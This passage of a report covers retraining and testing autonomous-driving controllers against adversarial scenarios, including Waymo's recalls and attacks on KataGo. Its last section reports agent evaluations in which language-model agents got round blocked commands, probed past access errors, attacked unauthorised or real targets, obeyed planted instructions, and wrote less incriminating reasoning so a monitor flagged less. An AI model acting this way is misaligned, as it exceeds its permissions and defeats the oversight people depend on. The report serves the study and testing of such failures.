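Importance weights make the same correction with fewer episodes. Engineers keep the hazards frequent but multiply each episode's contribution to the loss by its importance weight. If one pedestrian in 100 steps out during training, episodes where she steps out get a weight of 0.01, and episodes where she stays get 1.01. Practising 1,000 hazards then takes 100,000 episodes, and the policy still learns the real balance between stopping and driving on. If the policy outputs a probability that she will step out, engineers can instead correct it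 after training by dividing the odds by the oversampling factor. After hundredfold oversampling, odds of 1 to 100 become 1 to 10,000.

The weights also cancel any extra emphasis engineers wanted to give hazards. If the original policy hit pedestrians because the collision penalty was too small, weighted training will reproduce that behaviour. Engineers who want more caution should raise the penalty without changing the frequencies. They also need to know how often each hazard occurs in use.

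### Staying close to the original policy

When the original policy already drives well in ordinary traffic, engineers can penalise the retrained one for behaving differently. *ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) tests this on a small network that follows another car on a highway. The network receives the car's speed, its speed relative to the car ahead, and the headway (the gap divided by the car's own speed). It returns one number, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. It had learned to keep a headway of about two seconds by imitating the simulator's built-in driver.

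An adversary controls the car ahead and earns more as the headway shrinks. Limits on its speed and acceleration are meant to keep every collision avoidable. Retraining minimises

−L_adv + λ |a_new − a_old|,

where L_adv is the loss that the adversary is trying to reduce, a_new is the policy's action, and a_old is the action that the original policy would have taken in the same situation. The second term is called a distillation loss, and λ sets its weight.

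The researchers tested each version in ordinary highway traffic and then against newly trained adversaries, each of which had 2,500 episodes in which to cause collisions:

| Version of the policy | Average headway, ordinary traffic | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Average collisions per new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 |
| One fixed adversary, no distillation loss | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 |
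| One fixed adversary | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| One adversary that keeps learning | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 25 adversaries that keep learning | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50 adversaries that keep learning | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 |

The version without the distillation loss had the best crash count in the table, with no collisions, because it stayed an average of 585 metres behind the car ahead.

Adding the distillation loss reduced the headway to 3.3 seconds, but this version crashed 55 times in ordinary traffic and almost every time against new adversaries. It had adapted too closely to the one adversary it trained against. Training against 25 adversaries that kept learning cut collisions by 90% compared with the original policy and left the ordinary headway unchanged. Training against 50 adversaries gave worse results, possibly because the total stayed at 2,500 training episodes, which left only 50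 per adversary.

Kuutti and colleagues credit the distillation loss with preserving ordinary driving. However, their table doesn't include a version with 25 adversaries but without the distillation loss, so it's unclear how much the variety of adversaries contributed. The task, which has three inputs and no steering, is also much simpler than city driving.

The main drawback of this remedy is that it also trains the policy to copy the original's mistakes. If the original keeps its speed when a pedestrian steps out, the distillation loss penalises the retrained policy for learning to brake. Engineers could reduce this problem by applying the loss only in ordinary scenarios.

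### Raising the difficulty gradually

Ma and colleagues found that some cars failed so often early in adversarial training that they never recovered. A gradual curriculum addresses this by starting with mostly ordinary traffic and mild attacks.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* increases both the frequency and the intensity of the attacks. They appear in 10% of episodes at first and in 90% from the middle of training onwards. To control intensity, the researchers tune one copy of their generator, SAGE, mainly for realism and another mainly for aggression, and then blend the parameters of the two:

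θ = (1 − m) θ_realistic + m θ_aggressive.

As m rises, the attacking vehicle goes from keeping to its lane to cutting in sharply or braking suddenly.

The results for ordinary traffic, from 70 test scenarios, include a policy trained only on replays of recorded traffic:

| Training | Route completed | Crashes | Average speed | Average jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 72% ± 4 | 23% ± 2 | 9.03 m/s | 27.5 |
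| SAGE | 77% ± 2 | 16% ± 5 | 9.27 m/s | 25.0 |
| CAT | 67% ± 2 | 18% ± 5 | 7.21 m/s | 28.2 |
| Attacks from written rules | 63% ± 4 | 13% ± 0 | 6.00 m/s | 28.2 |

Replay-only training falls halfway between SAGE and CAT on route completion, so SAGE seems to have improved progress in ordinary traffic and CAT seems to have reduced it. Stress training evidently doesn't have to make ordinary driving worse.

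It is harder to tell how much the curriculum contributed, because SAGE's attacks are also more realistic than CAT's and the study's ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, cover parts of the generator but not the curriculum.

A curriculum that ends with attacks in 90% of episodes also does little to prevent forgetting late in training. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) arrived at a curriculum that ends with quiet traffic instead. They ran an evolutionary search over training mixtures for 12 generations of ten candidates, training a policy on each mixture for 25,000 steps and keeping the mixtures whose policies then drove best. They condensed the successful mixtures into six stages. Dense, fast traffic comes in the third stage, and the last two stages are slow, well-spaced traffic and then smooth, steady traffic.

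On 100 ordinary scenarios from Waymo's dataset, policies trained in this order crashed in 13.2% of cases. The rate was 18.2% with replay alone, 15.2% with a conventional easy-to-hard curriculum and 16.2% with CAT. On 83 scenarios from another dataset, nuScenes, the staged policies crashed about as often as the replay-only ones (21.9% and 22.2%), though they left the road less often. The results table has no adversarial test, so it doesn't show whether ending with quiet traffic weakens a policy's response to hazards. The search also takes 3 million training steps, but engineers can reuse the resulting sequence to train each policy in 300,000 steps.

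### A separate emergency controller

If one network can't represent both ordinary driving and emergencies, engineers can leave the original controller unchanged, train a second one for emergencies, and add a switch that decides which one drives. Ordinary behaviour then changes only if the switch activates the emergency controller when there is no emergency, which could make the vehicle needlessly cautious.

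Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out, and the switch detects 99% of those who do but wrongly activates for 1% of those who stay. In 10,000 passes, it will respond to about one real hazard and 100 false ones. For false alarms to be no more common than real hazards, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. The switch must also activate early, because an emergency controller that takes over at 50 km/h, 12 metres from a pedestrian, can't stop the vehicle in time.

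Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, built a switch of this kind into a training method called SAGE-RL, which is separate from the SAGE generator. Several networks predict what will happen over the next few moments. The program combines their predictions into a danger score,

F = βc + (1 − β)u,

where c is the predicted probability of a safety violation, u is the uncertainty of the predictions, and β sets the balance between them. An expert controller takes over when F exceeds a threshold, and the threshold falls when recent predictions have been poor. Once in control, the expert keeps driving for a short period, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

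Because unfamiliarity raises the score and lowers the threshold, this switch can also activate on a new road that is safe. When the researchers moved a trained car to a different route with some unfamiliar vehicles, takeovers rose immediately, then declined as the policy adapted.

SAGE-RL uses the switch only during training. The policy learns from what the expert did during each takeover, giving more weight to actions that seem better than its own, and then drives alone in the final test. On 100 test scenarios, with results averaged over five training runs, the policies performed as follows:

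| Training method | Success, ordinary | Crashes, ordinary | Speed, ordinary | Success, adversarial | Crashes, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (SAC) | 71.0% | 21.2% | 9.26 m/s | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| Earlier safety-oriented method (FNI-RL) | 83.8% | 12.4% | 8.87 m/s | 63.8% | 29.0% |
| SAGE-RL | 88.4% | 8.8% | 8.79 m/s | 79.6% | 13.2% |

The SAGE-RL policy drove 5% more slowly than the standard one in ordinary traffic, but it succeeded far more often and accelerated and braked more gently. The lower speed therefore looks more like better driving than needless caution. The researchers had removed the switch, so the results don't show how well it would work on the road.

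The researchers, like Mei and colleagues in their tests of AlignADV, compared policies trained separately with different methods. Neither study retrained one good policy to see which abilities it lost.

### What to compare before and after

Developers who retrain a controller still have the old version, so they can compare the ordinary behaviour of the two directly. They draw a set of ordinary scenarios at the frequencies expected in use, keep it out of training, and run both versions on it. Each scenario should have the same starting state and the same random numbers for the other road users in both runs, although in closed loop the runs will diverge once the two versions act differently.

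Crashes alone are a poor guide to ordinary driving. In the last row of the SAGE study's table, the policy trained on attacks from written rules had the fewest crashes, but it drove a third more slowly than the replay-only policy and completed less of its route. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose by only about 3%, so it would not have revealed the problem either. Developers also need to record speed and progress along the route.

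Needless braking is the most direct measure of conservative behaviour, but it needs an exact definition. In a simulator, engineers can save the state just before the car brakes and rerun the scenario with the car holding its speed. If the car passes everyone with, say, at least a metre to spare, the braking looks needless. One rerun can mislead, because a pedestrian who stays on the kerb this time might have stepped out. Engineers should repeat the rerun with different random behaviour from other road users, and count the braking as needless only if the estimated risk of not braking falls below a limit they chose beforehand.

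Averages over a whole drive can also hide a large local change. Suppose pedestrians stand near the road along 2% of a route, and the retrained car halves its speed there. The journey takes only about 2% longer, which is easy to overlook, but the car now holds up traffic at bus stops. Developers should report each measure separately for situations that resemble the hazards used in retraining.

### How many scenarios the check needs

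Suppose the old version completes 95% of ordinary scenarios and the developers will tolerate a fall of no more than one percentage point. A test of the new version then has to rule out a larger fall. Finding no significant difference between the versions isn't enough, because a small test will seldom detect one even if the new version is much worse.

Let p be the completion rate and δ the tolerated fall. If each version runs on its own independent sample of n scenarios, the variance of the difference between their observed rates is about 2p(1 − p)/n. For a one-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power, the normal distribution gives multipliers of 1.645 and 0.842, and so

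n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ² = 6.18 × 0.095/0.0001 ≈ 5,900 scenarios per version.

The test has a 5% chance of passing a version whose true completion rate has fallen by exactly one point, and an 80% chance of passing a version that is as good as the old one. With 5,900 scenarios for each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.4 points, so the new version passes only if its observed fall is less than about 0.34 points. The developers would accept a version that is really half a point worse, but they need about four times as many scenarios to give it the same 80% chance of passing.

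Running both versions on the same scenarios reduces the number, because most scenarios are easy or hard for both. Let d be the share of scenarios that one version completes and the other doesn't. If the versions are equally good overall, the formula becomes

n = 6.18 × d/δ².

If retraining changes the outcome in 2% of scenarios, about 1,240 scenarios are enough. If it changes the outcome in 4%, about 2,500 are needed. When the two versions' outcomes are unrelated, d is 9.5% and the formula gives 5,900 again. Developers can first estimate d from a small trial run.

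These numbers refer to independent scenarios. Making 60 variants of each of 100 recorded scenes doesn't give 6,000 independent tests, because a controller that fails on one variant of a scene tends to fail on the others, and likewise for success.

Published studies of adversarial training typically use about 100 test scenarios. With a crash rate of 15%, the standard error is

√(0.15 × 0.85/100) ≈ 3.6 percentage points.

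The error is about 5 points for the difference between two policies tested on separate samples of that size. These studies reduce it by testing both policies on the same scenes, but readers can't work out by how much because the tables give only overall rates.

Researchers often train each policy several times with different random seeds and report how much the results vary. This variation reflects randomness in training but not the choice of test scenarios, because every run is tested on the same ones. Ye and colleagues report a crash rate of 18.2% ± 1.1 over five runs for their replay-only policies on the Waymo scenarios. For a single policy with that crash rate, the choice of 100 scenarios adds a standard error of about 3.9 points, which the ± 1.1 doesn't include.

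More seeds can remove only part of that error. Suppose that 10% of all possible scenarios cause a crash whichever seed is used, and each of the others causes a crash with about 5.6% of seeds, for an overall crash rate of 15%. With 100 scenarios, even infinitely many seeds would reduce the standard error only from 3.6 to 2.8 points, because the sample might contain 6 or 14 of the scenarios that always cause a crash instead of the expected 10. Testing a single policy on 400 scenarios would reduce it to 1.8 points. A developer about to release one controller also needs to know how that controller drives, which an average over five others doesn't show.

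### Accepting, reweighting or rejecting

With a limit for each measure set before retraining, developers can calculate a one-sided 95% bound on how much worse the new version might be, and apply a rule such as this:

| Ordinary scenarios | Stress scenarios | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Every bound is within its limit | Fewer failures | Accept |
| A bound exceeds its limit, but the true change may not | Fewer failures | Run more ordinary scenarios |
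| A change clearly exceeds its limit | Fewer failures | Reweight and retrain |
| Crashes have clearly increased | Any result | Reject |
| Any result | No fewer failures | Reject |

Suppose each version is tested on 5,900 independent scenarios and the old one completes 95%. If the new one completes 94.8%, the true fall could be as large as 0.9 points, which is within the limit of one point. At 94.5%, the fall could be as large as 1.2 points, so the developers need more scenarios. At 93%, the fall is probably at least 1.3 points, and they should retrain.

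Crashes need a separate test, because a competent policy may have none in 5,900 ordinary scenarios. Developers can use importance sampling to compare the two versions' crash rates, and should limit the difference to much less than one percentage point.

"Reweight" here means applying whichever remedy fits the fault. If the base rate is wrong, the developers should correct the importance weights. If the policy has forgotten ordinary behaviour, they should add ordinary scenarios or a distillation loss. If the network's capacity is too limited, a larger network or a separate emergency controller is more promising. In each case, they should start again from the original policy, since the retrained one may already have lost the behaviour they want to preserve.

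Developers also need to limit how many versions they test. A version that is exactly one point worse than the old controller has a 5% chance of passing. If they test ten such versions on independent sets of scenarios, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, compared with 14% for three versions. If the third version fails, they should keep the old controller in service and reconsider the training scenarios.

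## Testing the retrained controller on fresh scenarios and in the real world

A retrained controller can stay within every limit on ordinary driving and pass all its training scenarios, yet still fail on new hazards. For example, if pedestrians stepped out from behind parked vans in the training scenarios, the controller might have learned to slow down wherever something hides the kerb, or only to brake beside vans. On 300 new scenarios with buses and hedges instead of vans, the first policy might fail 5 times and the second 250 times.

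Gaps of this size do occur. After training against one fixed adversary, Kuutti and colleagues' car-following policy crashed almost every time against new ones.

### The order of tests

Developers can arrange the fresh tests so that each removes something the controller might have relied on:

| Test | What is new | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-out scenarios from the same generator | The individual scenarios | Memorised cases |
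| 2. Scenarios from a different generator | The kinds of hazard and the way other road users move | Reliance on the first generator's habits |
| 3. An adversary retrained against the new controller | A search aimed at its current weaknesses | Faults that retraining missed or created |
| 4. Another simulator | Images, physics and timing | Reliance on simulator artefacts |
| 5. A test track | Real sensors, tyres, brakes and computing delays | Errors that both simulators share |
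| 6. Supervised use | Real traffic, weather and roadworks | Situations nobody thought to simulate |

The early tests are cheap and safe, so developers can run thousands of scenarios before anyone sits in the car. Testing in this order also helps them find the causes of failures. If a policy passes a set of scenarios in one simulator and fails the same set in another, the cause is probably a difference in images, physics or timing.

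Held-out scenarios have to differ from the training scenarios by more than a few random numbers. If developers make 20 variants of one recorded street and train on 15 of them, the other five still have the same kerb, buildings and parked cars. All variants of a recording should therefore go into the same set.

The scenarios in the second test should contain something the controller could not have learned from the first generator. In *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, Agarwal and Chinchali retrained the vision networks of simulated robots on images altered to make each robot's controller perform badly. One of the robots was an aircraft taxiing along the centre line of a runway. They then tested the networks on three sets of images: ordinary images, altered images, and images unlike the training data, which for the aircraft showed the runway at night.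 On ordinary images, the retrained networks did about as well as the others. On the unfamiliar images, they gave up to 36.2% better control than networks trained with standard data augmentation, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and blur. The result on unfamiliar images is the most useful of the three because the adversary did not make those images.

A test track allows far fewer runs than a simulator. By the rule of three, 60 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 5% with 95% confidence, a bound too loose to be much use for rare events. Track runs are more useful for checking the simulator. Suppose a simulated car stops 2 metres short of a dummy pedestrian, but the real car stops only 0.8 metres short in the same scenario. The simulator has overstated the margin by 1.2 metres, and developers should recheck every scenario that the simulated car passed by less than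 1.2 metres.

A track test may also leave some parts of the car untested. At Mcity, where the near-miss researchers tested their retrained vehicle, Feng and colleagues sent their car the positions of virtual vehicles by radio. This tests the brakes and steering but not the cameras.

In supervised use, a trained operator sits behind the wheel in ordinary traffic. Waymo follows a similar order when it expands, running closed-course trials before phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

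A serious failure at any stage sends the developers back to the first test, because retraining to correct the fault produces a new controller.

### Transfer to another benchmark

Most of the training studies described earlier trained and tested their systems in the same simulator. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) instead tested its retrained systems on a benchmark with different scenarios and different software for producing the camera images.

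The scenarios start as ordinary drives from nuScenes. Each scene is rebuilt in 3D, so that a program can move a vehicle and compute what the car's cameras would then have recorded. The program picks a point that the car reached 5 to 15 seconds later in the recording and sends another vehicle towards it, timed to arrive at the same moment. It then computes a path on which the car brakes or swerves out of danger, so each hazard comes with a demonstration of how to avoid it. These paths account for how a car turns but not for its full dynamics, so a real car might not be able to follow all of them.

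The program attempted 1,060 of these encounters, and 188 passed the checks on geometry and image quality. The researchers trained the controller on 100 of them, mixed with 100 ordinary scenes, and held out 20 from other recordings.

They retrained two driving systems that plan from camera images, UniAD and SparseDrive. SparseDrive plans with a fixed set of 18 typical paths, so the researchers first added nine evasive ones, which they derived from the demonstrations. The final test was NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that puts the car on a collision course with a vehicle that is oncoming, stationary or approaching from the side. The collision rates were as follows, with the overall rate a plain average of the three types:

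| System | Frontal | Stationary | Side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, retrained | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, 27 paths, not retrained | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, 27 paths, retrained | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

Adding paths without retraining did not help SparseDrive, but retraining the enlarged version halved its collision rate. The table has no row for SparseDrive retrained with its original 18 paths, so it is unclear whether the nine new ones were necessary. UniAD improved with stationary vehicles and got slightly worse with the other two types.

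The results on the held-out scenarios would have led a developer to expect the opposite. In those open-loop tests, retraining cut UniAD's average error, the distance between its planned position three seconds ahead and the demonstration, from 16.77 to 1.99 metres, but raised SparseDrive's from 1.97 to 2.39 metres. Both systems planned fewer collisions after retraining. Distance from a single demonstration is a poor measure of safety because a car can avoid a collision in more than one way.

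Theocharous and colleagues suggest that SparseDrive transferred better because it had ready-made evasive paths to choose from, though they did not test this explanation. Closed-loop driving may also have hurt UniAD, because after one small mistake the car has to plan again from a position that no demonstration covers.

The benchmark tests each system in 2,000 runs, using 100 random variations of each of 20 scenarios. UniAD's change of 1.5 points could therefore easily reverse on another 20 scenarios. SparseDrive's fall of 24.5 points is much harder to attribute to the choice of scenarios.

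However, the benchmark was probably not entirely fresh. SparseDrive's closed-loop performance peaked after the second of five passes through the training data and then declined, and the researchers reported results for the version from the second pass. They describe no closed-loop test other than NeuroNCAP, so they seem to have used it both to choose that version and to evaluate it. If so, 28.2% is somewhat optimistic. The decline also suggests that more training on one generator's scenarios can make a policy worse on another's. NeuroNCAP also uses nuScenes recordings, so the test does not show transfer to other cities or cameras.

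Every scenario in NeuroNCAP calls for evasive action, so a car that had become needlessly cautious could also score well. On ordinary nuScenes scenes, UniAD's plans hardly changed. SparseDrive, which gained most in emergencies, also changed most in these scenes. Its average error at three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and its planned collisions rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. A closed-loop test in ordinary scenes would be needed to show whether it now brakes or swerves without reason.

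### Adversaries that train again

An adversary can adapt to the controller's new weaknesses, unlike a fixed benchmark. Games give clear evidence of what happens when it does, because their rules define what counts as a win and which attacks are allowed.

In the simulated wrestling game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. When researchers trained a new blocker from scratch against a fixed runner, it learned to win without touching the runner. The blocker lay on the ground and moved strangely, and the runner, which had never encountered such poses, lost control of its movements.

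After retraining against this blocker, the runner beat it but lost to the ordinary blocker, which it had previously matched. Training against both opponents restored its performance against the ordinary blocker. The researchers then trained another blocker from scratch, which beat the repaired runner but lost to the original runner. The repair had evidently introduced a new weakness.

Even runners trained against five adversaries and the ordinary blocker were easy to beat, perhaps because the network was too small to cope with six opponents. Some results formed loops, in which blocker A beat runner 1, runner 1 beat blocker B, blocker B beat runner 2, and runner 2 beat blocker A. The narrowest win in such a loop was only about 54%, but such loops mean that results against one adversary cannot rank two controllers in general.

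The same thing has happened to much stronger players. The Go program KataGo plays better than any human, yet an adversary learned to beat it with ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo misjudges. KataGo's training then included such positions, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the program gradually became immune to the original adversary, so a regression test against that adversary would have suggested that the weakness was completely fixed.

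The researchers then continued training the adversary against the repaired KataGo, which took the equivalent of 1,155 days on one graphics processor. The adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, and seven of 40 games (17.5%) when it used 100,000. With so few games at the higher setting, the true rate could be from about 7% to 33%, but a superhuman program should not lose any such games.

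*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) repeated the test with later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training. New adversaries still beat the strongest version from the end of 2023. One adversary, which does not use rings, won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 search steps by repeatedly inducing it to give away two stones. This attack weakens more than the ring attack when KataGo searches further. A human expert could reproduce the attacks, so they don't depend on a computer's precision.

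KataGo's extra training helped, since the adversary needed more computing for each percentage point of its win rate than it had against the unprotected program. According to the earlier Go study, much more adversarial training could plausibly make the computing needed to exploit KataGo impractical. Developers of a driving policy can measure progress in the same way. If an adversary needed 2,000 episodes to find a solvable collision with the old policy and needs 150,000 with the new one, the policy has improved, even though the search still succeeded.

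The comparison is fair only if the adversary works within the same limits each time. The rules of Go fix those limits, but the developers of a traffic simulator choose how fast a pedestrian can accelerate, and they can make the adversary fail by tightening that limit. Real pedestrians, unlike Go opponents, hardly ever try to make the controller fail, so a driving policy can be safe enough to use even if a simulated adversary can still defeat it. A new adversary is useful mainly for testing whether a repair works against attacks other than the one that prompted it.

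### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's fleet had trouble with flooded roads and closed freeway lanes in 2026, after driving more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo gives this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the filing for a recall of 3,791 vehicles, and The Next Web (2026) reports that the incident happened in San Antonio. The car would have passed a simulation test that checked only whether it detected the water, or one that accepted any reduction in speed. To catch the fault, developers would have to vary the depth of the water and require the car to stop when it was too deep.

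Waymo narrowed the operating domain the same day, changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood while it worked on a permanent remedy. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The work-zone failures began in Phoenix, where six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes these seven entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway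 hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising work zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started driving on freeways again on 25 June.

Waymo cars kept entering closed freeway lanes. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which draws on the car site Carscoops, reports eight entries between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off work area on 9 November. Two days later, California banned driverless Waymo cars from its freeways for both testing and passenger service, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The Straits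 Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then halted freeway operations across the country and, on 19 November, filed another recall over closed lanes while it was still developing the remedy.

A second recall filed that day concerned police officers directing traffic. In May, a Waymo car had correctly stopped at an officer's signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. To catch this fault, a simulated scenario has to continue after the car stops, while other traffic blocks its view of the officer, so that developers can see whether the car still obeys the signal.

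Waymo's school-bus failures had followed a similar course to its work-zone failures. In September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the defect to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. But most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the repair. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

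These cases show that similar failures can remain after a software repair, and that a fleet with a good crash record can have serious faults. None of the entries into closed lanes caused a collision, so a comparison of crash rates would omit them all. Failures can also cluster when every car runs the same software. The 13 entries in the spring happened on only three days.

It is harder to tell whether the June update made entries less frequent. There were 13 in April and May and 11 from 1 October to 9 November, but comparing the rates would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered in each period. The number of cars may also have grown.

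The recalls don't establish that inadequate simulation caused the failures. Waymo left the cause field blank in both the flood filing and the work-zone filing of 2 July, and neither filing mentions simulation. Waymo had announced its World Model in February, but that doesn't show whether it simulated these particular situations. There are several possible explanations, and each would call for a different remedy. Waymo may never have simulated these situations, or its simulated closures may have been too tidy. It may also have simulated them well and judged the remaining failures acceptable, or the fault may have lain partly in maps and closure notices outside the controller.

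### What an assessor should ask to see

Developers usually present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers what the argument should include but does not set pass marks for driving performance. The assessment method that UN vehicle regulators outlined in 2021 combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the developer and monitoring in service. An assessor who follows either still has to decide whether the tests are convincing.

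California's regulator now faces that decision. In April 2026, it adopted rules that strengthen oversight and enforcement, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It will keep Waymo off the freeways until the company demonstrates effective corrective action, including evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, as CBS News reports. Waymo says it will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. An assessor in this position could reasonably ask the following:

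1. **Which software version produced each result?** If the developer relies on miles driven by earlier versions, it should explain why they still count.
2. **Which closures did the developers use for training or for choosing between versions?** Reconstructions of the April, May and November events belong in a regression test, not in the evidence about new closures.
3. **How many independent closures did the car handle?** To support a failure rate below 1% per closure with 95% confidence, it needs about 300 without an entry. Seven cars passing the same cones on the same night count as roughly one.
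4. **Who searched for failures after the last change?** The assessor needs the search's limits, its computing budget and every solvable failure it found, including those the developers decided not to fix. A search by an outside team is more convincing.
5. **How well does the simulator match the track?** The developer should compare detection distances, delays and stopping distances in matched scenarios, with cones that are fallen, dirty or partly hidden as well as neatly spaced ones.
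6. **What became worse?** A car that leaves the freeway whenever it detects a cone will never enter a closed lane. The tests should therefore include cones on the shoulder and works on the opposite carriageway, where the car should carry on.
7. **What will happen if the repair fails?** The developer should state in advance how many entries will end freeway driving, including entries without a collision, and how quickly it can withdraw the whole fleet. It should test the restrictions too, since three cars entered a closed work area three days after Waymo had tightened its limits.

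## Simulated dilemmas for language-model agents

A language model becomes a controller, which developers call an agent, when they connect it to tools. It reads text, such as a user's request, a file or an error message, and returns text that a program carries out as an action, such as sending an email or running a command. Its serious failures are acts of misconduct, such as deleting data that nobody asked it to delete, getting round a security control, or telling its user that a check succeeded when it never ran one. Developers look for these failures in simulation, train against them and test again, as they do with cars, but the simulated world is mostly text.

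### Scenarios made of text

A typical scenario gives the agent a job, a task and a temptation. For example, an agent working as a company's software assistant must repair a program by five o'clock. The repair needs a manager's approval, but the manager is away, and one of the files contains her password. The agent can solve the scenario by reporting the obstacle and waiting. The files and mailbox are mock systems that return plausible replies but affect nothing outside the test.

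In closed-loop tests, written code can supply the replies to the agent, or another language model can generate them during the episode. Single-message tests miss anything that develops later in a conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised this weakness in a November 2026 paper, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

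A language model can write thousands of these scenarios at low cost, but implausible ones are hard to filter out automatically. A traffic simulator can reject a path that no car could follow, while no comparable formula rules out an implausible office. Failure is also harder to define. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests of that model, includes a test in which an automated reviewer has just blocked one of the agent's commands. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative. It fails if it tries a similar command or exploits a gap in the reviewer's settings. A person or, more often, another language model has to judge what counts as "similar" and "safer".

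Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in this test and three others:

| Situation | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer has blocked a command | Trying to get round the block | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access error stands in the way | Looking for a way past it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise has an easier, unauthorised target nearby | Attacking that target | 55.4% | 0% |
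| A message board urges improper actions | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have trained on them. OpenAI designed the third after an incident in 2026 and says it created no training scenarios to match. The tests compare two models that differ in many ways, so the results don't show which part of the training helped.

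The test is designed to isolate agents because agents in several 2026 evaluations reached real systems. In the most prominent case, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while working on hacking exercises like those in the third test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on simulated hacking tasks with no real network, using other language models to generate every tool's reply.

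### Rates without an ordinary distribution

Road-safety researchers can estimate how often pedestrians step into the road, but there is no agreed estimate of how often agents face a given situation, since users ask them for anything from a holiday booking to a database repair. Companies hold logs of their own traffic, but the mix of requests differs between companies and changes as people find new uses. Engineers therefore can't calculate importance weights, and a misconduct rate applies only to the scenarios used to measure it.

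The same model can exploit gaps in scoring at very different rates on different benchmarks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over 25 scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a rate of about 30% for the same model on another, unfinished benchmark. The wording of instructions can also affect a model's behavior. In AISI's hacking tasks, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

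OpenAI came closest to an ordinary distribution of tasks by using its own employees' work. It took 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its programming agent, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had the new model produce that turn. A language model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). The difference is nearly four standard errors if the flags are independent.

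That is good evidence of a difference in what the monitor flagged, but OpenAI cautions that internal programming tasks don't directly measure safety elsewhere. The method also replays each conversation until the final turn, so it can miss misconduct that builds up over a conversation. The monitor judged misconduct from the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI found that Astra includes less incriminating information there than Sol does, so some of the improvement may come from misconduct that the monitor could no longer detect.

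### An early experiment with human adversaries

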